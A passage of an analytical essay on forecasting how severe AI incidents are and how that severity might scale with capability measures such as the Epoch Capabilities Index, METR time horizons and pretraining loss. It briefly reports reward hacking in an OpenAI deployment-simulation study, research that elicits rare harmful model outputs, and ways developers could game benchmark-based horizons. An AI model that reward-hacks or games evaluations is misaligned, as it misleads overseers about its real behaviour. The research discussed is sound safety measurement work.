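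None of this shows that severity is constant. People now confide in chatbots about suicide, so a chatbot can contribute to a death in a way that a customer-service bot hardly could. One would test for a change by comparing the share of incidents above a fixed level of harm, rather than the worst case. With 149 incidents in 2023 and 362 in 2025, a test at the 5 per cent significance level would detect a doubling of the severe share from 5 to 10 per cent only about half the time.

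The ratings would also have to be consistent. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of ten incidents across ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard for detecting a trend. Rating errors create false extremes. If raters call 1 per cent of ordinary incidents severe, they add one or two false cases in a year with 149 incidents and three or four in a year with 362.

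Measuring losses in money would avoid the rating problem, but a change in the shape of the tail would still be hard to detect. When an analyst fits a GPD to k losses above a threshold, the standard error of the shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.21 for 50 losses and a shape of 0.5. The analyst would need about 1,000 losses above the threshold in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the shape from 0.5 to 0.7. That is nearly the total number of incidents, of every size and type, in the AI Incident Database in October 2025.

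## Measures of AI capability as candidate covariates

A forecaster can't tell from incident counts alone whether next year's AI systems will fail more badly than this year's. A covariate that measures the systems themselves might help, but a score on a single test soon stops being useful. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 86.4 per cent, and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2 per cent. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting their scores. Three other measures have stayed useful for longer: an index that combines many tests, the length of the tasks that a model can finish, and how well a model predicts text.

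### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests) into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that keeps scores between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent, and a model two units above scores 88 per cent.

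Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare those benchmarks on one scale. Suppose model A scores 50 per cent on an easy test, model C scores 50 per cent on a hard one, and only model B has taken both, scoring 88 per cent on the easy test and 27 per cent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, B is two units above the easy test and one unit below the hard one. The hard test is therefore three units more difficult, and C is three units more capable than A, although the two models have no test in common. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of their 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

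The equation does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It fits all the data jointly, so a model's value can shift slightly when results for other models are added. An analyst who uses the index as a covariate should record which version they used.

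Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 154, with a confidence interval from about 152 to 158. The best models have been gaining about 16.6 points a year, according to the Epoch trend that Ivanov cites in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. If that rate continued, they would be near 170 at the end of 2026. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence interval spans five months of progress at that rate.

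### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in hours of human work. It pays people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that METR takes a task's length to be the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For each AI model, METR then fits

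P(success) = σ(α(ln h − ln t))

where t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. Its chance of success is 70 per cent on a half-hour task and 80 per cent on a 12-minute task, so its "80 per cent horizon" is only a tenth of its 50 per cent horizon.

METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold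 increase each year.

Hours of work are easier to interpret than index points, but the estimate depends on which tasks METR includes. *How to game the METR plot* notes that an earlier version of the task set had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them computer security contests. A company could have trained its model on such contests to lengthen the model's measured horizon. The update added longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for some of them.

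The choice of curve also matters. People, like models, fail more often on longer tasks, so one could define the horizon as the task length at which a model's success rate drops below the human rate. If the two rates fall at nearly the same pace, the curves cross only at an extremely long task length or not at all. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from this kind of comparison.

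### Prediction loss, or perplexity

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the fragment that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical value of p (its geometric mean) rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

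In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published these measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. Under this proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross one until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for such limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

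Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. It measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone would lead developers to expand this second stage, which might be more dangerous. Kaplan's figures compare OpenAI's loss with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The Chinese technology column 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, lists them:

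| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If incidents depend on what a finished model can do, using pretraining loss as a covariate would be misleading, because it would assign the same risk to GPT-4o and o3 and a higher risk to GPT-4.5.

Ivanov measured the size of this problem in 19 open-weight models. He predicted each model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of improvement of the best open models. A forecaster who used loss as a covariate would therefore also need to include release date, to account for everything that happens after pretraining.

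Companies might also manipulate their loss, though they have little reason to unless a limit or a penalty depends on it. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it assigns zero probability to text that does occur, but it could be as capable as any other model. A more immediate problem for forecasters is that each company measures loss on its own private code, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's values aren't comparable.

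Pretraining loss is also harder to project than its smooth history suggested. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, the 2026 improvement would have taken seven years.

### Whether any of these scales has equal steps

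Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has an interval scale, with steps of equal size, as temperature does. Every measure can rank models roughly, but the sizes of the gaps between models depend on choices its designers made.

The gaps between ECI scores depend on the logistic curve that the index uses to relate capability to benchmark performance. On this curve, a rise from 95 to 99 per cent on a benchmark represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 50 to 84 per cent. On a straight line, the second rise would represent more than eight times as large a gain as the first. The two shapes fit the data almost equally well. In a comparison cited by Lewis, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent explained 86.8 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores, and the logistic curve explained 86.4 per cent.

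Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because most reasonable curves give broadly similar results. He is more worried about how people choose benchmarks. Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and since 2024 many have tested mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, where the newest models are strongest. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The ECI method can correct for steeper slopes, but only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape.

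Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, and growth in METR's horizon by 40 per cent that October. These results may not confirm each other, because the same kind of artefact could have produced both accelerations. METR's task set also joins very short software actions to longer tasks that probably separate models more sharply. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since reasoning models arrived at about the same time and may have sped up progress.

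His simplest argument compares the two charts. They describe largely the same models, but the ECI rises in roughly a straight line while the time horizon rises exponentially. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two releases would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids this implausible result but doesn't guarantee that equal steps on the log scale are equal steps in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

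Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That follows from the assumed curve and is not a separate finding. A set of tests with identical slopes would be better, because each extra unit of capability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. Lewis accepts that this is a real interval scale. But it would measure the ability to answer test questions, and equal steps on it might not be equal steps in the ability to do research or break into a network.

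A forecaster of incidents may not need to settle what capability really is. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), and Epoch AI estimated at the index's launch that about 5 points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. Suppose incidents per use rise by 10 per cent for each ECI point. They then rise by 61 per cent for each doubling of the horizon, and a model can use either number, provided the analyst states the formula. Lewis's objection still has force, because the formula has to come from incident data. Physicists could predict the change in heavy rain per degree before anyone fitted it, and no theory predicts the change in incidents per ECI point. (The spacing also affects forecasts for models beyond the range of the data.)

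Early thermometers had a similar problem, since mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm. Scientists eventually found a scale that didn't depend on the liquid, and Lewis allows that AI researchers might do the same. But thermometers with different liquids gave nearly the same readings, and scientists could use the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed points. Measures of AI capability produce curves with different overall shapes and have few such fixed points.

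### Evidence for more than one kind of ability

A single index also assumes that models differ only in how much general ability they have. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't literally true. Their equation predicted scores well on most benchmarks with enough data, but it underestimated the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and of several Gemini models on one that involves images.

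Models with similar ECIs can score very differently on a single benchmark. In one set of Epoch AI data, versions of Claude Opus 4.1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all have an ECI of about 138.6, but they scored 40, 64 and 73 per cent on the same set of competition mathematics problems.

Comparisons with people cause more trouble for a single index. Most people do nearly perfectly on some visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate science questions, and many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single value of C can reproduce both orderings. One extension of the ECI therefore gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark four weights:

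score = σ(w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + w₄C₄ − D)

The four abilities roughly represent abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks done independently, and older question-answering tests. A model with these four abilities predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a single index. But only about 6 per cent of the possible scores are available. Without extra assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. The data are therefore sufficient to reject a single ability, but not to establish which four should replace it.

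METR's latest results also suggest that AI abilities are improving at different rates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models keep improving on tasks with checkable answers but lag on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

### Which ability incidents should depend on

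The right covariate probably differs by type of incident. For computer intrusions, hacking skill is a more direct cause than general ability. A general index can also miss a dangerous model that is very good at one thing but scores low overall. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index includes many tests that its general index leaves out. Specialised indices are noisier because they use less data. Epoch AI gives a model a value for a field only if the model scores between 5 and 95 per cent on at least two benchmarks in that field.

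For AI agents that delete files or make unauthorised payments, the risk depends on how much people let them do alone and how often they fail. The time horizon is a poor guide to how often they fail. Suppose two agents both have a horizon of two hours, but one has a slope of 0.6 and the other 1.2. On five-minute tasks, the first fails 13 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent. Real models can also be uneven across task lengths. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, that model succeeded on a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and about half of those that take four to sixteen.

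Better reliability may not reduce the number of failures, because people may respond by giving agents longer tasks. If they always choose tasks at the agent's 80 per cent horizon, one task in five will fail however capable the agent becomes, and each failure will involve more work.

Other incidents depend on factors that none of these measures covers. Many recorded incidents involve systems that generate video, voice or images, but the ECI and the time horizon come mainly from tests of language models. When chatbots respond badly to users who mention suicide, it is often because of how developers trained them to behave. OpenAI's estimated failure rate on such conversations fell sharply during 2025, while its models became more capable.

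Even the direction of capability's effect on incident risk can be uncertain. A model that finds security flaws helps attackers break in and helps defenders fix the flaws first. Models with more hacking skill could increase successful attacks on organisations that are slow to install updates and reduce them elsewhere, much as warming can increase floods on one river and reduce them on another. A single coefficient fitted to all intrusions would average the two effects, and it would change if defenders fixed flaws faster.

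## Experiments on the tails of AI failure

Incident records leave exposure and reporting uncertain, and capability tests mostly measure how well models perform rather than how badly they can fail. Experimenters can avoid both problems by giving every model the same queries and keeping all the answers, so that they know the exposure exactly and no failure is missing for lack of a report.

### Forecasting the worst query

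A model that behaves well on 1,000 test queries may still fail when millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts such failures from the elicitation probabilities of queries. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same query differently each time. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that an answer to it shows a given bad behaviour, such as revealing dangerous information. Two queries may both get safe answers in a test even if p is one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second.

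Jones and colleagues converted each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, they assume that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + c

This is the tail of a Gumbel distribution, the ξ = 0 case of the GEV distribution. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to rarer queries.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same amount. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, so −ln p shrinks by a factor of 1.5. The line then predicts a p of about 0.2 per cent for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7 per cent for the worst in 100,000. But the slope of a line fitted to ten points has a standard error of roughly 45 per cent. Even if the starting point were exact, the forecast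 for 100,000 queries could easily be anything from 0.5 to 12 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast results for at least 10,000. Their baseline fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p for all the test queries, so ordinary queries determined its tail. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

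| Forecast | Straight-line tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployed queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line also underestimated the highest p less often, in 34 per cent of cases compared with 72 per cent. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Although 72 per cent of forecasts came within a factor of ten, the rest missed by a very wide margin. The errors were much smaller when Jones and colleagues counted any useful answer as bad, instead of calculating the probability of one exact sentence.

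### Whether deployed queries resemble test queries

The forecasts allow for more queries in deployment than in testing, but they assume that both sets come from the same distribution, which is a form of stationarity. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may put more capable models to new uses. The second possibility matters most for a capability covariate, because capability would then change the queries as well as the answers.

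In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) later tested how far conversations with one model can predict the behaviour of the next. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for tests built from difficult prompts.

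Predicting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rate would continue, though it did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. As with American rivers, a stationary forecast is hard to improve on where little has changed.

The largest error was 21-fold, for a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing what its developers intended. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect test environment, the shift from old conversations to new ones would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. This is good evidence that the same-distribution assumption holds reasonably well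 from one release to the next. It doesn't cover several years of change, or behaviours too rare to appear in a sample of this kind.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless-looking rewordings of a query can change the probability of a bad answer by several orders of magnitude. It also found that testing only one answer per query can hide differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when they produced only their most likely answer. Over 10,000 attempts at each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 64 per cent.

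Sampling a model often enough to see rare failures takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and corrected for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular bad answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

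In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that make models write extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method draws random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, generates similar prompts and repeats the selection. If each round keeps a tenth, three rounds reach prompts with a probability of about one in 1,000. The probabilities for their 12 models varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as rates in real use. Experimenters know the exposure exactly because they set it, but it may differ from the exposure that users create.

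### How severe the errors are

All these experiments measure how often a model fails and count each failure equally. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) measured severity instead, asking 21 open-weight models 10,000 factual questions and scoring the answers from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A correct answer scores 0, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an invented law or court case scores 4. Language models did most of the scoring, and three people checked 519 answers.

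Wang summarised each model's errors with a slope b, borrowed from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors with a score of at least m. Errors become ten times rarer with each extra point if b is 1, but only four times rarer if b is 0.6, so a lower b means a heavier tail. The line describes only errors above some threshold m₀. The estimate of b is 0.434/(m̄ − m₀ + 0.25), where m̄ is the average score of those errors.

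Wang found that larger models had lower values of b, and therefore heavier upper tails. This was for dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. Across 14 of them, the rank correlation between size and b was −0.56, barely beyond the 0.54 needed for significance with so few models. It was −0.86 across 11 models when people did the scoring. But the result depends on the threshold:

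| Threshold | Correlation between size and b |
|---|---|
| Chosen separately for each model | −0.56 |
| 1.5 for every model | +0.84 |
| 0.5 for every model | +0.79 |

Wang's explanation is that small errors dominate the slope when the threshold is low. On this view, the number of errors falls faster with severity in larger models at the low end of the scale, and more slowly at the top. However, the thresholds Wang chose for each model also vary with model size. Wang fitted five of the six smallest dense models from 3.0 upwards and most of the larger ones from 2.5 or lower, including one from 0.5. Recalculating b from Wang's error counts with a threshold of 2.5 for every model gives a correlation of about +0.7, so using one threshold reverses the sign even near the top of the scale.

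Comparing two models with almost the same error rate shows how different thresholds can affect the results. In the full results, Wang fitted DeepSeek-V3.2 with a threshold of 0.5 and Ministral-14B with a threshold of 2.5. The counts below come from a subset of 4,000 questions.

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope b | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| Errors of 2.5 or more, per million questions | 11,028 | 18,291 |
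| Errors of 3.0 or more, per million questions | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| Errors of 3.5 or more, per million questions | 501 | 752 |

By its slope, DeepSeek has a much heavier tail, but it made no more severe errors than Ministral.

Larger models seem to make fewer severe errors per question. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B made 53,000 to 63,000 errors scored 3.0 or higher per million questions, while every model with more than 10 billion parameters made fewer than 10,000. Unequal scoring may explain part of this gap. Two language models were supposed to score each answer, but the second score was often missing for small models, and Phi-3.5-mini had one for only 95 of 4,000 answers. An answer scored 3 and 2 averages 2.5, which is below the 3.0 cutoff, so models with two scores per answer will appear to make fewer severe errors. There is therefore only weak evidence that larger models have either heavier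 or lighter tails.

### A failed forecast from easy to hard questions

Wang also tested whether small errors on easy questions could predict severe errors on hard ones, and had set the criteria for success in advance. For each model, Wang fitted b to the two easiest of five difficulty levels and used it to forecast the number of errors of 3.0 or more on the two hardest. Four of the 21 forecasts came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were too low.

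The forecast failed because hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, which no slope fitted to easy questions could predict. The slopes themselves were similar, with b averaging 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones. In hydrological terms, the shape of the tail stayed about the same while the frequency of events increased. A forecast for more capable AI could fail in the same way if people give better models harder work.

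### Why a score from 0 to 4 is not a measure of harm

Wang's scale measures how wrong an answer is, but harm also depends on what someone does with the answer. An invented court case scores 4 whether a student reads it out of curiosity or a lawyer submits it to a judge. The scale also ends at 4, so it cannot separate serious errors from catastrophic ones, and its scores cannot have a heavy tail in the sense used for floods.

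Converting scores to losses would require knowing how fast harm grows with each point. Suppose each point multiplies harm by 10^c. The chance that harm exceeds x is then proportional to x^(−b/c), which is the tail of a GPD with shape parameter

ξ = c/b

With b = 1, the shape is 0.3 if harm doubles with each point, which describes a fairly ordinary insurance risk. If harm grows tenfold with each point, the shape is 1 and the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite. Seismologists can convert magnitude into energy with a physical formula, but nobody has such a formula for factual errors. The value of b also depends on how the scale is spaced. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the new ranking of models by b had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original.

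### Reliability, capability and task length

Other experiments test whether more capable models fail less erratically. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, running each task five times. They measured consistency as the average of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs in which a model completes a task. A task completed four times out of five scores 0.36, and one completed every time scores 1.

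Accuracy improved much more over the two years than overall reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task. But a model also scores 1 for consistency on a task it fails every time, so some of the smaller models' consistency may come from repeated failure on the same tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues scored safety separately, multiplying the chance that a model breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations. The newest leading models broke rules much less often in simulated customer service, and severe violations were rare. But the test used only 26 tasks, or 130 runs per model. A model that committed a severe violation in 1 per cent of runs would have a 27 per cent chance of committing none in 130, assuming the runs were independent. The results are useful evidence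 that violations have become less frequent, but the test is too small to measure the tail of severe ones.

Longer tasks seem to make failures more erratic. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found, across 11 model families, that agents fail by gradually drifting from the sequence of actions that successful runs share, rather than through one early mistake. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided each model's errors into a consistent part, or bias, and a random part, or variance. The share due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make more random ones on the hardest.

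Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, showed that the way of measuring randomness could produce the result about size. On multiple-choice questions, the measure is roughly

(share of answers that differ from the most common answer) / (share of answers that are wrong)

If the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal and the ratio is 1. A model that answers each question correctly eight times out of nine therefore counts as completely random, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. The ratio tends to rise as a model becomes more accurate, even if its answers vary less. On the same data, four other measures of inconsistency were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families tested.

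This objection doesn't explain the result about length. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, which should lower the ratio, but Hägele and colleagues found that it rose. When they compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more random, though similarly accurate. The evidence that failures become more erratic with task length is therefore stronger than the evidence that they become more erratic with capability.

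### What comparing models can show

AI researchers can rerun an old model if someone has kept it, whereas hydrologists can't rerun the twentieth century without greenhouse gases. By giving a model from 2024 and one from 2026 the same tasks, AI researchers can separate changes in the models from changes in how people use them.

Suppose the old model fails on 10 per cent of the short tasks people gave it in 2024. The new model fails on 4 per cent of those tasks, but on 12 per cent of the longer ones people give it now. A complete incident record would show the failure rate rising from 10 to 12 per cent. Testing the new model on the old tasks would show that it is safer on the same work, and that the failure rate rose because the tasks got longer.

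Experimenters can also collect more data instead of waiting for it. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000, with 80 per cent power, takes about 23,500 independent queries per model. However, more queries do not increase the number of models. Wang's result about size was based on 14 dense models, several from the same families, and the study excluded reasoning models and leading commercial systems. Size is also only a rough guide to capability, since a small recent model can outperform a large older one.

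## What a model of AI incident severity indexed to capability would need

Experiments can compare how often AI models fail on fixed tasks. A forecast of real losses also has to include how much people use each AI model, how many failures enter the record, and how much the worst ones cost. The Poisson distribution and the GPD have a place for each of these. For one AI model in one year, the number of recorded incidents with losses above a threshold u follows a Poisson distribution with

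mean = E × r × λ(C)

Here E is exposure, such as the number of tasks people give the AI model, r is the reporting rate, and λ(C) is the rate of severe incidents per task at capability index C. The amount y by which a loss exceeds the threshold follows a GPD whose scale also depends on capability:

P(excess greater than y) = (1 + ξy/σ(C))^(−1/ξ)

The logarithms of λ and σ can be linear in C, as with the scale in flood models, so that ln λ = a + bC and ln σ = c + dC. Each one-point increase in C then multiplies the rate λ by e^b and the scale σ by e^d. The shape ξ could also vary with C, but here it stays constant, as in most flood models.

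Together the two parts give the annual exceedance probability of a loss y above the threshold:

1 − exp{ −E × λ(C) × (1 + ξy/σ(C))^(−1/ξ) }

The calculation omits the reporting rate because unrecorded incidents also do damage. In an invented example, AI systems perform 1 billion tasks a year and cause two losses above $1 million per 100 million tasks. The amounts above that threshold have a scale of $4 million and a shape of 0.5. The average is then 20 severe incidents a year, and the chance that at least one in a year exceeds the threshold by more than $1 billion is 0.13 per cent.

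### Which data each term needs

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of this kind for cyber losses. In the model, the number of losses, their scale and the heaviness of the tail each depend on covariates and on a smooth curve in time. Frequency and severity need separate equations because they can trend differently. In the paper's data, recorded events rose until 2014 and then seemed to decline, while the mean and median loss trended upwards.

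Only 3,792 of 132,126 recorded cyber events were usable, meaning that they included both a monetary loss and details of the affected company. At that rate, just under 3 per cent, the 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database in October 2025 would yield about 34 usable losses. The real number is probably lower, since public AI incident databases rarely give costs in dollars, according to Trout and colleagues.

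| Term | Data it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure E | Tasks per AI model and type of use | Companies hold the logs and publish little |
| Reporting rate r | A complete record to compare with | Few exist besides California's collision reports |
| Rate λ(C) | Incidents that name the AI model | No agreed rule for counting repeated failures |
| Scale σ(C) and shape ξ | Losses in money or another fixed unit | Public records rarely include them |
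| Capability C | An index value for the version in use | General indices mostly cover language models |

The rule for counting incidents affects which losses enter the tail. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one AI model across many deployments. Suppose one fault costs 1,000 customers $10,000 each, and the tail starts at $1 million. The fault enters the tail if it is counted as a single $10 million loss, but not if each customer's loss is counted separately. Insurers faced the same problem after the attacks on the Twin Towers, when billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks were one event or two.

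New laws may improve the reporting rate for severe incidents. The EU AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, and California's SB 53 generally allows developers 15 days. But a new reporting duty also produces a jump in recorded incidents, and the EU definition mostly leaves out near misses, which could have supplied more data. Companies' own records are also incomplete. *Open Problems* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents, so a company that relied only on its monitors would miss many.

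### Pooling across AI models

The best argument for a capability covariate is that people use AI models of very different capability at the same time, so an incident analyst can compare a strong model with a weak one in the same month. Hydrologists can't make this kind of comparison with global temperature, which has only one value a year. Even with thousands of gauges, they still struggle to separate its effect from that of anything else that rises over time.

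When two covariates have correlation ρ, fitting both multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by 1/√(1 − ρ²), compared with uncorrelated covariates. With only yearly averages, capability and date might have a correlation of 0.98, which makes the standard error about five times as large. If having old and new AI models in use at the same time reduces the correlation to 0.6, the standard error is only 25% larger.

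Comparing AI models within the same month can also remove the reporting rate, r. In a hypothetical month, a model with index 150 has 40 recorded incidents in 200 million tasks, and an older model with index 130 has 30 in 300 million. The stronger model has twice as many recorded incidents per task, with a 95 per cent range of 1.3 to 3.2 for the ratio. If journalists and users report failures of both models at the same rate, r cancels and does not need to be estimated. If they are twice as likely to report failures of the newer model, reporting accounts for the entire difference.

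Testers can also measure capability before or when a company releases an AI model, whereas incident reports may arrive months after the event. A forecaster who trusted the fitted relation could therefore estimate the risk from a new model before it had any incident record.

However, pooling works only if AI models with the same index value have similar incident rates. Trout and colleagues describe a test in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from leading AI models of comparable capability and age. The results varied dramatically, apparently in large part because the companies had different safeguards. The equation for λ therefore needs a random term for each AI model:

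ln λ = a + bC + v

Suppose v has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a typical AI model is about 1.6 times better or worse than expected from its index. With ten AI models whose index values have a standard deviation of 7 points, the standard error of b is at least 0.5/(7 × √10), or 0.023 per point, however many incidents the record contains. In the invented month, the rate doubled over 20 points, which makes b about 0.035. Detecting that effect with 80 per cent power would take about 33 AI models. They would also have to be reasonably independent, but many come from the same few companies.

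### What the curve and the tail would leave uncertain

Suppose that analysts had good severity data for AI models with capability scores between 130 and 150, and found that the scale parameter rose from $1 million to $4 million. Extending this rise to a score of 170 gives $16 million on an exponential curve and $7 million on a straight line. With a shape parameter of 0.5, the chance of a very large loss is proportional to the square of the scale, so the two forecasts of that chance differ by a factor of (16/7)², or about five. With 20 severe incidents a year, the annual chance of a loss more than $1 billion above the threshold is 1.9 per cent on the exponential curve and 0.4 per cent on the straight line.

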